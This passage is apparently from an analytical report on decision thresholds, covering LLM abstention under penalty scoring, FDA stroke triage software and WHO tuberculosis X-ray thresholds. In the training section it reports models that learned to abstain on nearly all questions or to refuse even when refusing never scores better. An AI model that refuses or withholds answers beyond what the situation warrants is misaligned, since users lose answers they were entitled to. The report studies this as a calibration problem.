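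All ten models still scored below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. The problem was the models' stated confidence. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89% and was off by about 50 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were right more often, nine of the ten already scored above zero across all penalties, and the outside threshold raised scores slightly.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports the same rigidity in 11 models on GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Even with stated penalties of up to 100 points, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets nine out of ten answers right loses 9.1 points per question on average. Models built for step-by-step reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were no better and were sometimes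 among the least responsive to the penalty.

The four models in *Nature* responded when these barely did, perhaps partly because of wording. The *Nature* prompts offered partial credit for abstaining instead of warning of a penalty. A perfectly rational test-taker would treat the two as equivalent, but *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 mini reacts to them very differently. In its prompts, a right answer earned 1 point, an error lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, so the break-even confidence was 70%.

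Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 means a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure of being right. But the share of errors among the answers GPT-5 mini gave hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut that share to 28.5%, although the model also withheld about a third of the answers it would have got right. Under those scoring rules it should never have answered, so even here it was reacting to the size of a number more than working out which choice had the higher expected score.

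Wording can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues also ran a small trial with penalties and saw similar performance. It might matter that they used larger models than most of those in RiskEval, or that their questions tested recall more than reasoning.

It is easy to make a model abstain more often, but harder to make it abstain on the questions it would get wrong. When Zong and colleagues simply told Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it declined 99.8% of the questions. Asking for a confidence figure along with the answer helped. Adding that request to an otherwise unchanged prompt raised the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 25% to 56%, and the model was better at withholding its wrong answers while keeping its right ones.

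The most capable models in these experiments date from late 2025. The results may not hold for newer models, whose developers have had more than a year to train on prompts like Kalai's.

### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues blame the way models are trained. Developers often finish training with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. After thousands of such steps, a sentence in the prompt about penalties has little effect. Their alternative, *Reinforced Hesitation*, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtracts a chosen penalty for a wrong answer.

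They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, so it wasn't abstaining at random. Heavier penalties made training less stable. At 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles before it recovered, and at 20 it ended up abstaining on everything.

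They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but abstentions rose from almost zero to 34% and right answers fell from 88.6% to about 63%. The model lost roughly three right answers for every error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than about three times as bad as a missing answer.

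The scores in this table follow from the shares of right and wrong answers on MATH.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score if errors are free | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each of these three models outscores the other two only at the penalty it was trained on, because training gave it a fixed level of caution. The first keeps answering when the penalty for errors is high, and the last keeps refusing when there is no penalty. The pattern has exceptions. Among all five models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on MATH, the model trained at the tested penalty scored highest at three of the five penalties, with the models trained at neighboring penalties close behind or ahead. The gaps were much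 wider on the logic puzzles. The model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20, while the model trained at 10 scored 0.56 at that same penalty of 20.

A leaderboard with a single penalty for wrong answers would therefore rank the wrong model first for some of its readers. This is a fairly direct argument for designing the test around how the model will be used.

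The specialists can also work in sequence, with the most cautious model trying each problem first and passing it on if it abstains. On MATH, using all five got 90.0% of problems right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. But wrong answers rose back to almost 10%, because the last model nearly always answers. Abstaining prevents an error only if the next model or person to get the question is more likely to answer correctly or to abstain when unsure. Stopping before the last model left 6.9% of problems wrong and 4.6% unanswered.

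### One model for every penalty

An open rubric is meant to let one model handle every penalty, so that a developer doesn't have to train and store a separate model for each. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by drawing the penalty for each problem at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. Abstention rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across models each trained on a single penalty. A model trained at a constant 3.6, the average of the five penalties, did slightly better. The researchers suspect that the changing penalty acted partly as noise in training, so the model learned a response to the average.

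Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had the same problem with Kalai's own prompt. They drew t uniformly between 0 and 1, and their model, Qwen3-4B, learned to refuse at about the same rate whatever t the prompt stated. It refused too often even at t = 0, where refusing never scores higher than answering. The choice of range probably contributed. The penalty t/(1 − t) grows so fast as t approaches 1 that its average over the range is infinite, so a model that responds only to the average is better off refusing.

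Terven and colleagues describe another way that training can fail to teach a model the penalty for a wrong answer. Their method samples several responses to a question and rewards each one according to how far it outscores the others. At a threshold of 0.6, a right answer scores 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. At 0.9, they score 0.1 and −0.9. The gap is 1 in both cases, so if none of the sampled responses is an abstention, the threshold cancels out and the model learns nothing about it. With the original scores, the gap grows with the penalty, but that only pushes the model harder toward right answers over wrong ones. The training still includes no example of abstention being rewarded.

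Terven and colleagues' own results with Qwen3-14B were inconclusive. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions the trained model answered fell by 2.0 percentage points. It fell by 2.2 points for a control model whose training reward ignored the threshold. With only three training runs per method, they can't rule out that changing the reward with the threshold helps.

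### Applying the threshold outside the model

Wu and colleagues got better results once they removed the threshold from the prompt. Their model gives an answer and a confidence p, and a program withholds the answer if p is below t. To train the model, they rescaled the reward and averaged it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This gives a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. This reward equals a correctness reward minus the Brier score, and it assumes the same even spread of thresholds that Flores and colleagues found implicit in that score.

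On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the small model gave right answers a higher confidence than wrong ones about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, while the small model solved 40%. Judging whether an answer is right is apparently a separate skill from finding it, and a model can learn to judge its answers without losing accuracy.

Some of the skill carried over to SimpleQA, although the training had included only mathematics. On SimpleQA, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 70% of the time, up from 56% before training. But it answered under 6% of the questions correctly, and its confidences were off by about 46 percentage points. They were good enough for choosing which answers a person should check first, but far too high to compare with a fixed threshold.

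Users could also see the model's confidence and decide for themselves whether to rely on its answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that many applications should instead withhold doubtful answers, particularly from people who ignore low-confidence warnings.

Terven and colleagues had their clearest success with a filter of this kind. They did not change the answering model, but trained a separate scorer to estimate whether each answer was right. On TriviaQA, they compared it with a filter that used the model's own confidence, corrected for miscalibration. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the scorer raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%.

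They then applied the scorer to another set of factual questions, NQ-Open, without adjusting its probabilities, and its average score was below zero. This was partly because strict grading rejected some right answers that used unexpected wording, but correcting the grades of the answers a person had reviewed still left the average slightly negative. If the scorer's probabilities were accurate, no more than 15% of the answers that passed a threshold of 0.85 should have been wrong. The actual share was 11% on TriviaQA and 34% on NQ-Open.

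## Stroke software cleared for triage but read as diagnosis

When a filter withholds doubtful answers, people have to work out what a missing answer means. Hospitals have faced this problem with stroke software for several years. In February 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Viz.ai's ContaCT, which searches brain scans for a *large vessel occlusion*, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries. Specialists can often remove the clot through a catheter, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. The FDA cited an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives patients an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life.

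### What the FDA cleared

The software works on CT angiograms, which use injected dye to show the arteries. According to Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, *ContaCT*, it traces the large arteries, measures how far the dye has filled them and compares that length with a fixed threshold of 60 mm. If the length is below the threshold, the software alerts a neurovascular specialist through a phone app, where the specialist can preview compressed images. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads the original scan in the usual order. ContaCT's benefit comes from involving the specialist before the radiologist has called.

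Viz.ai ran ContaCT on 300 scans from two US sites. Neuroradiologists had found a blockage in about half of them. The software flagged 87.8% of the blockages and left 89.6% of the other scans unflagged. It exceeded the pass marks, which the FDA redacted from the public summary.

The evidence on speed is thinner. Only 85 of the 300 radiology reports recorded when the radiologist had contacted the specialist, and 44 of those concerned a blockage that ContaCT also found. For these 44 patients, the specialist was notified after an average of 59 minutes in usual care, while ContaCT sent its alert after an average of 7. The FDA accepted that the subset might be biased but assumed that the gap was too large for bias to explain. The 7 minutes also exclude the time a specialist takes to notice the alert. *How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke by Modern Technologies* reports that at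 another hospital, usual notification took 32 minutes and Viz.ai's software about 5, a gap roughly half as large.

Viz.ai didn't study whether doctors read scans better with the software's help. According to the FDA's summary, the only diagnostic output was the notification.

### Why a miss was supposed to cost nothing

The FDA considered the four possible outcomes. When the software correctly flags a blockage, the specialist gets involved sooner. After a false alarm, the specialist spends time opening the scan and dismissing it, but the FDA thought this too brief to affect the patient. When the software correctly sends no alert, care proceeds as usual. The same is true when it misses a blockage, because a radiologist still reads the scan and calls the specialist, so the FDA concluded that a miss carries "no risk compared to standard of care for the patient".

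By this reasoning, an alert is worth sending even if it is much more likely to be false than true, because a false alert wastes a few minutes and a real one might save somebody's speech. ContaCT was easily accurate enough to meet that low decision threshold.

The argument about misses fails if a doctor takes the lack of an alert to mean there is no blockage. The doctor may then stand down the stroke team or stop pressing for an urgent reading, and the patient waits longer than they would have without the software.

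At the hospital with the 32-minute wait, the lack of an alert was weak evidence that a patient had no blockage. Viz.ai's software missed 23 blockages there, and about 5% of the scans it left unflagged had one. Skipping the radiologist's reading for unflagged patients would mean missing one blockage for every 19 unnecessary readings avoided. That makes sense only if a missed blockage is less than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary reading. Probably no one would accept that ratio, since a missed blockage may disable a patient for life and an unnecessary reading only takes some of a radiologist's time.

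An alert is also weaker evidence than the test set suggests. When half the scans show a blockage, as in the test set, ContaCT's sensitivity and specificity make about nine alerts in ten correct. At the second hospital, only about one scan in five showed a blockage, so the same sensitivity and specificity would make two alerts in three correct. The hospital's actual figure was 77%, because the software raised fewer false alarms there. Both figures are below the four in five that the invented harm ratio for risky treatment required.

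The FDA had listed the risk that doctors might use the output to diagnose. It called this and the device's other risks minor, and relied on design testing and labeling to control them. According to the label, the software's findings were "not for diagnostic use beyond notification".

### Two products in two hospitals

Several years later, the FDA funded a study of how such software performed in ordinary use, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage* (Kunst and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected consecutive emergency stroke scans from two hospitals that used different products, 704 from hospital A and 642 from hospital B. They compared each product's output with the original radiology reports. The maker of hospital B's product reported 87.8% sensitivity and 89.6% specificity, the same figures as in ContaCT's clearance,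 but did not specify which arteries these figures covered.

The choice of arteries mattered a great deal. The internal carotid carries blood into the brain and feeds the middle cerebral artery. That artery's first stretch is called M1, and the branches after it divides are called M2. The widest count also includes the other main arteries close to their origin, such as the vertebral and basilar arteries, which supply the back of the brain.

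| Arteries counted | Sensitivity, hospital A | Unflagged per 100 blockages | Sensitivity, hospital B | Unflagged per 100 blockages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 15 | 90.7% | 9 |
| The same, plus M2 | 68.5% | 32 | 76.4% | 24 |
| All proximal segments | 59.9% | 40 | 59.4% | 41 |

In the largest arteries, hospital B's product did slightly better than its maker had reported, while hospital A's found 85.3% of blockages, against a reported 97%. The maker of hospital A's product had claimed that it covered only the internal carotid and middle cerebral arteries, so part of the drop to 60% in the bottom row comes from including other arteries. But the patient's doctor doesn't know in advance which artery is blocked, and an unflagged scan looks the same in every case.

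Other studies found a similar pattern. In one described in *Artificial intelligence in ischemic stroke images*, Viz.ai's software caught every blockage at the end of the internal carotid, 93% of those in M1 and 49% of those in M2. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* reports 69.2% for M2 in a multi-center evaluation and notes that patients with blockages further along the arteries may still benefit from having the clot removed.

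The software produced no result for 79 scans at hospital A and 20 at hospital B. Viz.ai's test protocol had allowed the company to exclude scans with metal artifacts, missing slices or badly timed dye, but a hospital still has to treat the patients whose scans have these faults. The study may also overstate the software's accuracy, because it wouldn't count a blockage as missed if the original radiologist had overlooked it too.

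Of 100 patients with a blockage in any of the arteries in the bottom row, the software flags about 60. If the hospital uses it for triage, specialists learn of those patients about 50 minutes sooner, according to the FDA's figures, and the other 40 wait for the radiologist as they would have anyway. If doctors take the lack of a flag to mean there is no blockage, the 60 still benefit, but the other 40 wait until a radiologist reports the blockage, or until they get worse and somebody looks again. For some of them, it may then be too late to remove the clot.

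### How phone alerts encouraged the drift

The software could end up being used for diagnosis without any hospital deciding to use it that way. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023), whose members helped carry out the study, described how the alerts could lead to this. The software almost immediately sends its result to the people who decide on treatment, usually through an app from the same maker, with little or no warning that the result is for triage only. The radiologist hasn't read the scan yet, so can't correct the result first.

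The original argument has a serious weakness. The clearance relied on the radiologist to make a miss harmless, but the software is useful because it alerts a specialist before the radiologist reads the scan. During the 50 minutes it saves, the only other reading is the specialist's own, from compressed images. The ACR was especially concerned about places where no radiologist is available to read scans in real time.

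In April 2022 the FDA told health care providers that information from real-world use suggested some of them might not know what the software was for. Its letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. The FDA asked clinicians never to let the software replace a radiologist's interpretation, to remember that an unflagged scan may still contain a blockage, and to find out which arteries their product was designed and tested for.

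The FDA didn't say in the letter how often doctors had misread the output, or whether any patient had been harmed. It evidently thought the problem was widespread enough for a national reminder, but the problem's size is unknown. A reminder is a fairly weak remedy. A warning in the app would do more good, because that is where a doctor is looking when an alert arrives at night. The FDA said it was working with manufacturers to inform users. In July 2023 it added the study by Kunst and colleagues to the letter and left its recommendations unchanged.

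### A separate class for each task

ContaCT was the first product of its type, and US law automatically puts a new type of device in the strictest class. The FDA moved it to a lower class and published rules for similar products as *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). Other makers could then use the quicker 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

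Under the rules, triage software can't highlight a spot on the image or take a scan out of the reading queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every patient. Software that does more belongs in another class.

| Class | What the doctor gets | What the maker has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | An alert that a scan may be urgent | The software's own accuracy, and whether it gets urgent scans seen sooner |
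| Detection | A mark on a suspicious part of the image | Whether readers find more with the software's help |
| Diagnosis | A score for a suspicious finding that the doctor has picked out | Whether readers judge findings better with the software's help |
| Detection and diagnosis | Both marks and an assessment | Whether readers do better at the combined task |

For the last three classes, makers usually run a reader study, in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. This can reveal problems that testing the software alone would miss. If a program marks 95% of tumors but radiologists stop looking carefully at the unmarked parts of the image, they could find fewer tumors than before.

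A triage test can't reveal this, because it doesn't involve a doctor making a diagnosis. ContaCT's speed results show only when the alert went out, whereas the rule's example of effective triage is a shorter time until clinicians review the images.

The FDA has kept these classes separate while relaxing its rules. In 2020 it made some detection software easier to clear, but not diagnosis or triage products, as Ridley reported in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. Software that combines detection and diagnosis has its own order, the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software*.

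### The petition to skip review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt many products in all four classes from review before sale. A maker would need one earlier clearance and a plan for monitoring the new product after sale, training its users and telling them how it works. The existing testing requirements would stay in force (FDA, 2025), but the FDA would not check the results before hospitals started using the product. By law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the FDA had not answered within 180 days.

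Under the petition's rule, which Carey quotes in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a triage clearance could exempt only later triage products, while a clearance in any of the other three classes would count for all three. So Harrison.ai accepted that success at triage doesn't show that a company can build diagnostic software. It disagreed with the FDA about how much evidence one detection or diagnosis product provides about the next.

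After the decision, Harrison.ai restated its case in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, which says that radiologists in Sydney or London can use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, while American patients wait for products that companies must clear a few findings at a time. It estimates that about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks involve AI. It also supports replacing reader studies, which are slow and expensive, with tests of the software alone, arguing that clinicians routinely check its output, but the FDA's stroke letter is evidence against relying on those checks.

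Most of the 45 or more public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) argued that radiology AI can fail silently, through a missed finding or a wrongly ordered queue, and that every new intended use brings its own ways of failing. Building good mammography software takes engineering skill, but it is weak evidence that the same company's lung software will work.

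The ACR (2026) took a more conditional position and listed changes it would want if the FDA granted the petition. Its members worried that hospitals would have to do the checking without being paid for it. The ACR also suggested that reader studies might matter less if only people qualified to interpret scans unaided could use the software. But ContaCT's intended users were already neurovascular specialists and others with similar training, and even qualified users can treat the absence of an alert as a negative result, particularly when no radiologist has read the scan.

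The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that detection and diagnosis software need different methods of evaluation because finding a suspicious spot is a different task from scoring one that a doctor has already found. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice when a change had made a product worse. After a mammogram, for instance, a doctor often can't tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy, so the doctor would discover a false alarm only after the patient had undergone a procedure that better software might have spared her.

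According to the FDA's letter, the agency had put every submission under one product code on hold over several years, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA took this as evidence that an earlier clearance doesn't guarantee good testing the next time, while Harrison.ai took it as a sign that the FDA's requirements need another look. The hold rate alone can't settle this, because unreasonable demands and poor studies would both produce it. It would help to know how many of the products had real faults and how many companies only had to supply more paperwork. But the FDA has the better argument on the narrower question of whether an earlier clearance can replace review, since experienced companies kept submitting tests that it found inadequate.

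### Declaring a narrow use to pass

One objection to judging software by its intended use is that the developer chooses the use. Viz.ai declared ContaCT a notification tool and didn't have to show that doctors diagnosed better with it, although its algorithm searched for the same blocked arteries as a diagnostic product would. A company could exploit this by declaring whichever use has the easiest test and leaving customers to discover the others. Nothing in the FDA's documents suggests that Viz.ai intended this, but the incentive exists, and the company doesn't bear most of the consequences when a hospital uses the software in ways the label doesn't cover.

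In its comments on the petition, the ACR says that a company might seek clearance for a simple product only to qualify for an exemption for a harder one, or might pick the wrong product code for an exempt device, by accident or on purpose. It also says that intended-use statements have sometimes described users so vaguely that they encouraged medical use beyond what the device was suited for. Harrison.ai, by contrast, complains that companies narrow their products' uses by removing findings to satisfy the FDA, and that the FDA doesn't track how often this happens. Both organizations assume that companies adjust the use they declare to the test they expect, which seems very likely.

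The best argument against requiring a diagnostic standard is that it would have kept a useful triage tool out of hospitals for longer. *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions* cites a cluster-randomized trial, which randomized whole groups of patients, in which AI detection of blocked arteries was associated with shorter treatment delays. That is much better evidence than ContaCT's 44 patients. The evidence that patients recover better is weaker. According to *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, most studies measure speed, and the effect on clinical outcomes remains uncertain. Still, if minutes matter as much as the FDA's estimate suggests, approving the software a year later would have harmed patients.

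On the FDA's figures, alerts for 60 of 100 patients save about 51 minutes each, or roughly 3,100 minutes in total. Misuse would cancel that gain if doctors' trust in the absence of an alert delayed care for the other 40 by an average of 77 minutes compared with usual care. At a hospital that saves only 27 minutes per alert, an average delay of about 40 minutes would be enough. These estimates are rough because they assume that a faster alert speeds up treatment by the same amount and that every minute counts equally. But delays that long are quite possible if a doctor has mistakenly ruled out a blockage.

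Neither the 300-scan test nor the speed comparison measured this delay. A hospital could estimate it from its own records by comparing the time to treatment for patients whose blockages the software missed with that for similar patients treated before it bought the software. If the missed patients now wait longer, doctors are probably taking the lack of an alert to mean there is no blockage, or alerts for other patients are taking up the specialists' time. Either way, the FDA's assumption that a miss leaves the patient no worse off would be false at that hospital. With this check, the FDA could keep an easier test for triage software while requiring the maker or hospital to ensure that the software is still used as declared after the sale.

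The need for such a check grows as triage products cover more conditions. Hall reported in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* that the FDA cleared a2z-Omni-Triage in November 2026. The software looks for nine findings in scans of the abdomen and pelvis, including a perforated bowel and a collapsed lung. A doctor who gets no alert from it might be tempted to rule out all nine.

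## Tuberculosis and breast screening with a pass mark for each use

Some doctors read stroke alerts as diagnoses despite a warning on the label. Tuberculosis programs that use software to read chest X-rays leave less to the doctor, because they decide in advance what happens after each result. Someone whose X-ray scores above the program's threshold should have a laboratory test before starting treatment, while someone who scores below it usually has no further test for tuberculosis.

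The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in its *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) that 10.8 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2023, but health services diagnosed 8.2 million that year. In national surveys, about half of the people found to have the disease report no symptoms, so asking about coughs misses many of them. X-rays can catch some of these cases, but many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists.

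### From X-ray to score

The software scores each X-ray, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, for abnormalities typical of tuberculosis in the lungs. The screening program picks a threshold and refers everyone who scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more people with tuberculosis but also refers more people without it.

Since 2021 WHO has conditionally recommended, on low-certainty evidence, that programs may use such software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation covers both what WHO calls *screening* (checking people who haven't sought care) and what it calls *triage* (sorting people who have come to a clinic). Both are triage in the broader sense of selecting cases for further examination.

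WHO's experts assessed screening and triage separately, for reasons given in *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*. Typically, fewer than 5% of people in a screening program have tuberculosis, compared with 10 to 20% of those in triage. Screening also finds earlier disease, which can look different on an X-ray. Missing an illness in someone who sought help also has different ethical consequences from missing it in someone who didn't.

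The experts compared three products with human readers, without knowing the brands. The evaluators had set each product's threshold so that it found 90% of confirmed cases, then measured its specificity. In triage, specificity ranged from 25% to 79% across products and places, according to a WHO draft specification for manufacturers (2024). Human readers had specificities of 36% to 63% and sensitivities of 89% to 96%. WHO concluded that software and people differed little.

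That conclusion is reasonable on average but is weak evidence about one product in one clinic, where the software could be much better or much worse than a radiologist. The evaluators also chose their thresholds after seeing which patients were ill, which a clinic can't do. But the human readers in the studies were probably more skilled than the general practitioners who read X-rays in many clinics.

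The draft specification calls for each use to be validated separately. It recommends more than 3,100 participants for a triage study in which 10% have tuberculosis, and more than 15,350 for a screening study in which 2% do, because measuring sensitivity requires enough people with the disease. Six products met WHO's standards for screening in 2025, according to an announcement reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The draft also states that accuracy studies don't show whether patients benefit. Benefit depends on whether people who score high get a laboratory test and then treatment, and needs separate studies.

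### Pass marks for referral and for treatment

WHO also publishes target profiles for developers, setting out what a new tuberculosis test should achieve, whether it uses X-rays, blood or breath. The 2025 edition renamed triage tests "screening tests" and set three minimum standards, depending on what follows a positive result. A separate profile covers diagnostic tests, which confirm the disease. *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 update of this diagnostic profile, which is meant for tests that let a health worker start treatment the same day.

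| What follows a positive result | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmatory test | 90% | 80% |
| Another screening test, then a confirmatory test | 90% | 60% |
| A confirmatory test, in areas that existing tools don't reach | 60% | 98% |
| Treatment, after a test on sputum | 80–90%, depending on the setting | Above 98% |
| Treatment, after a test on another sample, such as urine | 65–80%, depending on the setting | Above 98% |

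WHO calls these figures indicative, and it judged the X-ray software against human readers rather than against them. The best specificity in the triage evaluations was 79%, below the 80% minimum for a test that leads straight to confirmation.

The standard for treatment allows fewer false alarms but can allow more missed cases. A simple urine test that finds only 65% of cases may still be worth having, because it can be used for children and others who can't cough up sputum. WHO's experts did not accept a similar reduction in specificity for any diagnostic test.

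The tests in the 60% and 65% rows have nearly the same accuracy, but one leads to another test and the other to treatment because they are used on different groups of people. Of 1,000 people in a community where 1% have tuberculosis, a test with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 6 ill people and about 20 healthy ones, so fewer than one in four positive results are correct. Of 1,000 clinic patients, 10% of them ill, a test with 65% sensitivity and the same specificity flags 65 ill people and 18 healthy ones, so nearly four in five positive results are correct.

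### One score, two standards

Suppose a clinic X-rays 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, and the software scores each patient from 0 to 100. The accuracy figures in this example are invented.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Good enough to refer? | Good enough to treat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 80% | 90 | 180 | Yes | No |
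| 70 | 75% | 94% | 75 | 54 | No | No |
| 90 | 40% | 99% | 40 | 9 | No | No |

A patient who scores 55 is above 40, a threshold that meets the 90/80 standard, so the clinic should send a sample to the laboratory. But the software isn't accurate enough to diagnose tuberculosis at any threshold in the table. Only a third of the 270 patients above 40 have the disease, so treating all of them would give 180 healthy people months of drugs they don't need. Raising the threshold to 90 removes most of the false alarms but misses 60 of the 100 ill patients, which fails even the most lenient sensitivity standard.

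A laboratory test does better than an X-ray because it detects the bacteria. An X-ray shows only what the lungs look like, and old scars can resemble active disease. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* found that most of the products were significantly less accurate in people who had previously had tuberculosis.

If the laboratory test has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and its mistakes are unrelated to the software's, it correctly identifies 81 ill patients among the 270 referred and wrongly diagnoses about 4 healthy ones. Testing all 1,000 without the software would have found 90 ill patients but wrongly diagnosed 18 healthy ones.

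Using the software first therefore means the clinic misses 9 more cases per 1,000 patients, but it also spends less. At the highest prices in WHO's profiles, $3 for screening and $8 for a laboratory test, the clinic would spend $8,000 on testing everyone and $5,160 on using the software first. If it spent the full $8,000 on the cheaper method, it could check about 1,550 people and find about 126 cases instead of 90. This only works if there are more people to check who are just as likely to be ill, but in a country that misses many cases there probably are. This potential gain is a good reason not to hold the software to the diagnostic standard.

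How often a positive confirmatory test is right also depends on who takes it. WHO illustrates its 90/80 standard with a community of 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis. Screening refers about 200 people, including 9 of the 10 who are ill. After the confirmatory test, the program diagnoses tuberculosis in 8 of the 10 people who have it and in 4 who don't, so 4 of its 12 diagnoses are wrong, compared with about 4 in 85 in the clinic. WHO wants about 5% of referred people to have tuberculosis, because researchers have evaluated the diagnostic tests in populations with roughly that prevalence.

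### Why sites choose their own threshold

In the evaluations that WHO reviewed, the same product at the same threshold performed very differently from place to place, so WHO considers local calibration "essential". Many products also don't come with a preset threshold. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* explains how to choose one. Each site collects X-rays and laboratory results from local people, and an online tool then shows how many cases each threshold would miss, how many healthy people it would refer, and what the follow-up tests would cost.

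Two sites with identical patients might still choose different thresholds. A well-funded clinic can set a low threshold and test almost everyone with a suspicious X-ray. A district that screens 1,000 people a week and can afford 100 laboratory tests has to set the threshold so that a tenth of them score above it. WHO notes that matching human readers' specificity might be better for screening than matching their sensitivity, because poorer health systems often can't afford to follow up many false positives.

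Local thresholds have drawbacks. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* reports that choosing a threshold is contentious among policymakers and difficult for new users, and that early programs had no structured way of doing it. According to the Stop TB Partnership, an international body that supports tuberculosis programs, only the manufacturer can change the threshold in the software. The Partnership also lists a strategy called "set and forget", in which a site takes a threshold from earlier experience or published research and never changes it.

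A site that adjusts its threshold as it goes can count its false alarms but not its misses if it sends only people with high scores for laboratory tests. To count misses, it would have to test some people with low scores too. WHO's toolkit describes a cheaper safeguard, in which a person rereads all the X-rays that the software marked abnormal and a tenth of those it marked normal. This could reveal some misses, but only those a human reader can see.

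A software update can also make a carefully chosen threshold wrong. The Stop TB Partnership gives preliminary figures comparing two versions of CAD4TB, a widely used product, with Xpert, a laboratory test.

| Version and threshold | Cases found | Laboratory tests avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Version 6, threshold 60 | 92% | 43% |
| Version 7, threshold 60 | 88% | 55% |
| Version 7, threshold 50 | 90% | 52% |

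Version 7 is the better product overall, but a clinic that upgraded and kept its threshold at 60 would miss 12 cases in every 100 instead of 8, putting its sensitivity below the 90% minimum. Its staff might not notice, because the most visible change would be a smaller laboratory bill. Lowering the threshold to 50 would raise sensitivity to 90% and still avoid more tests than the old version did.

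In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used 12,890 X-rays to compare old and new versions of two rival products, CAD4TB and qXR. Both new versions had a significantly higher AUC, but ranking patients better doesn't show that the old version's threshold still works. In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) call for regulation as well as caution from users. This seems right, since a small clinic can't easily repeat a calibration study after every release.

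A threshold can also become less reliable in a new population, as happened with the stroke flag in the outpatient clinic. If the clinic in the example takes its X-ray machine into a community where 1% of people are ill, at most one in 23 flags at the threshold of 40 will be correct, instead of one in three. Scott (2025) notes that the right threshold for community screening is still unclear.

### The MASAI trial

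In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed only one reader. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

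*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to only one reader each. Per 1,000 women, about 900 mammograms would be read once and 100 twice, for a total of 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. The expected saving of 45% is close to the 44.2% the trial measured.

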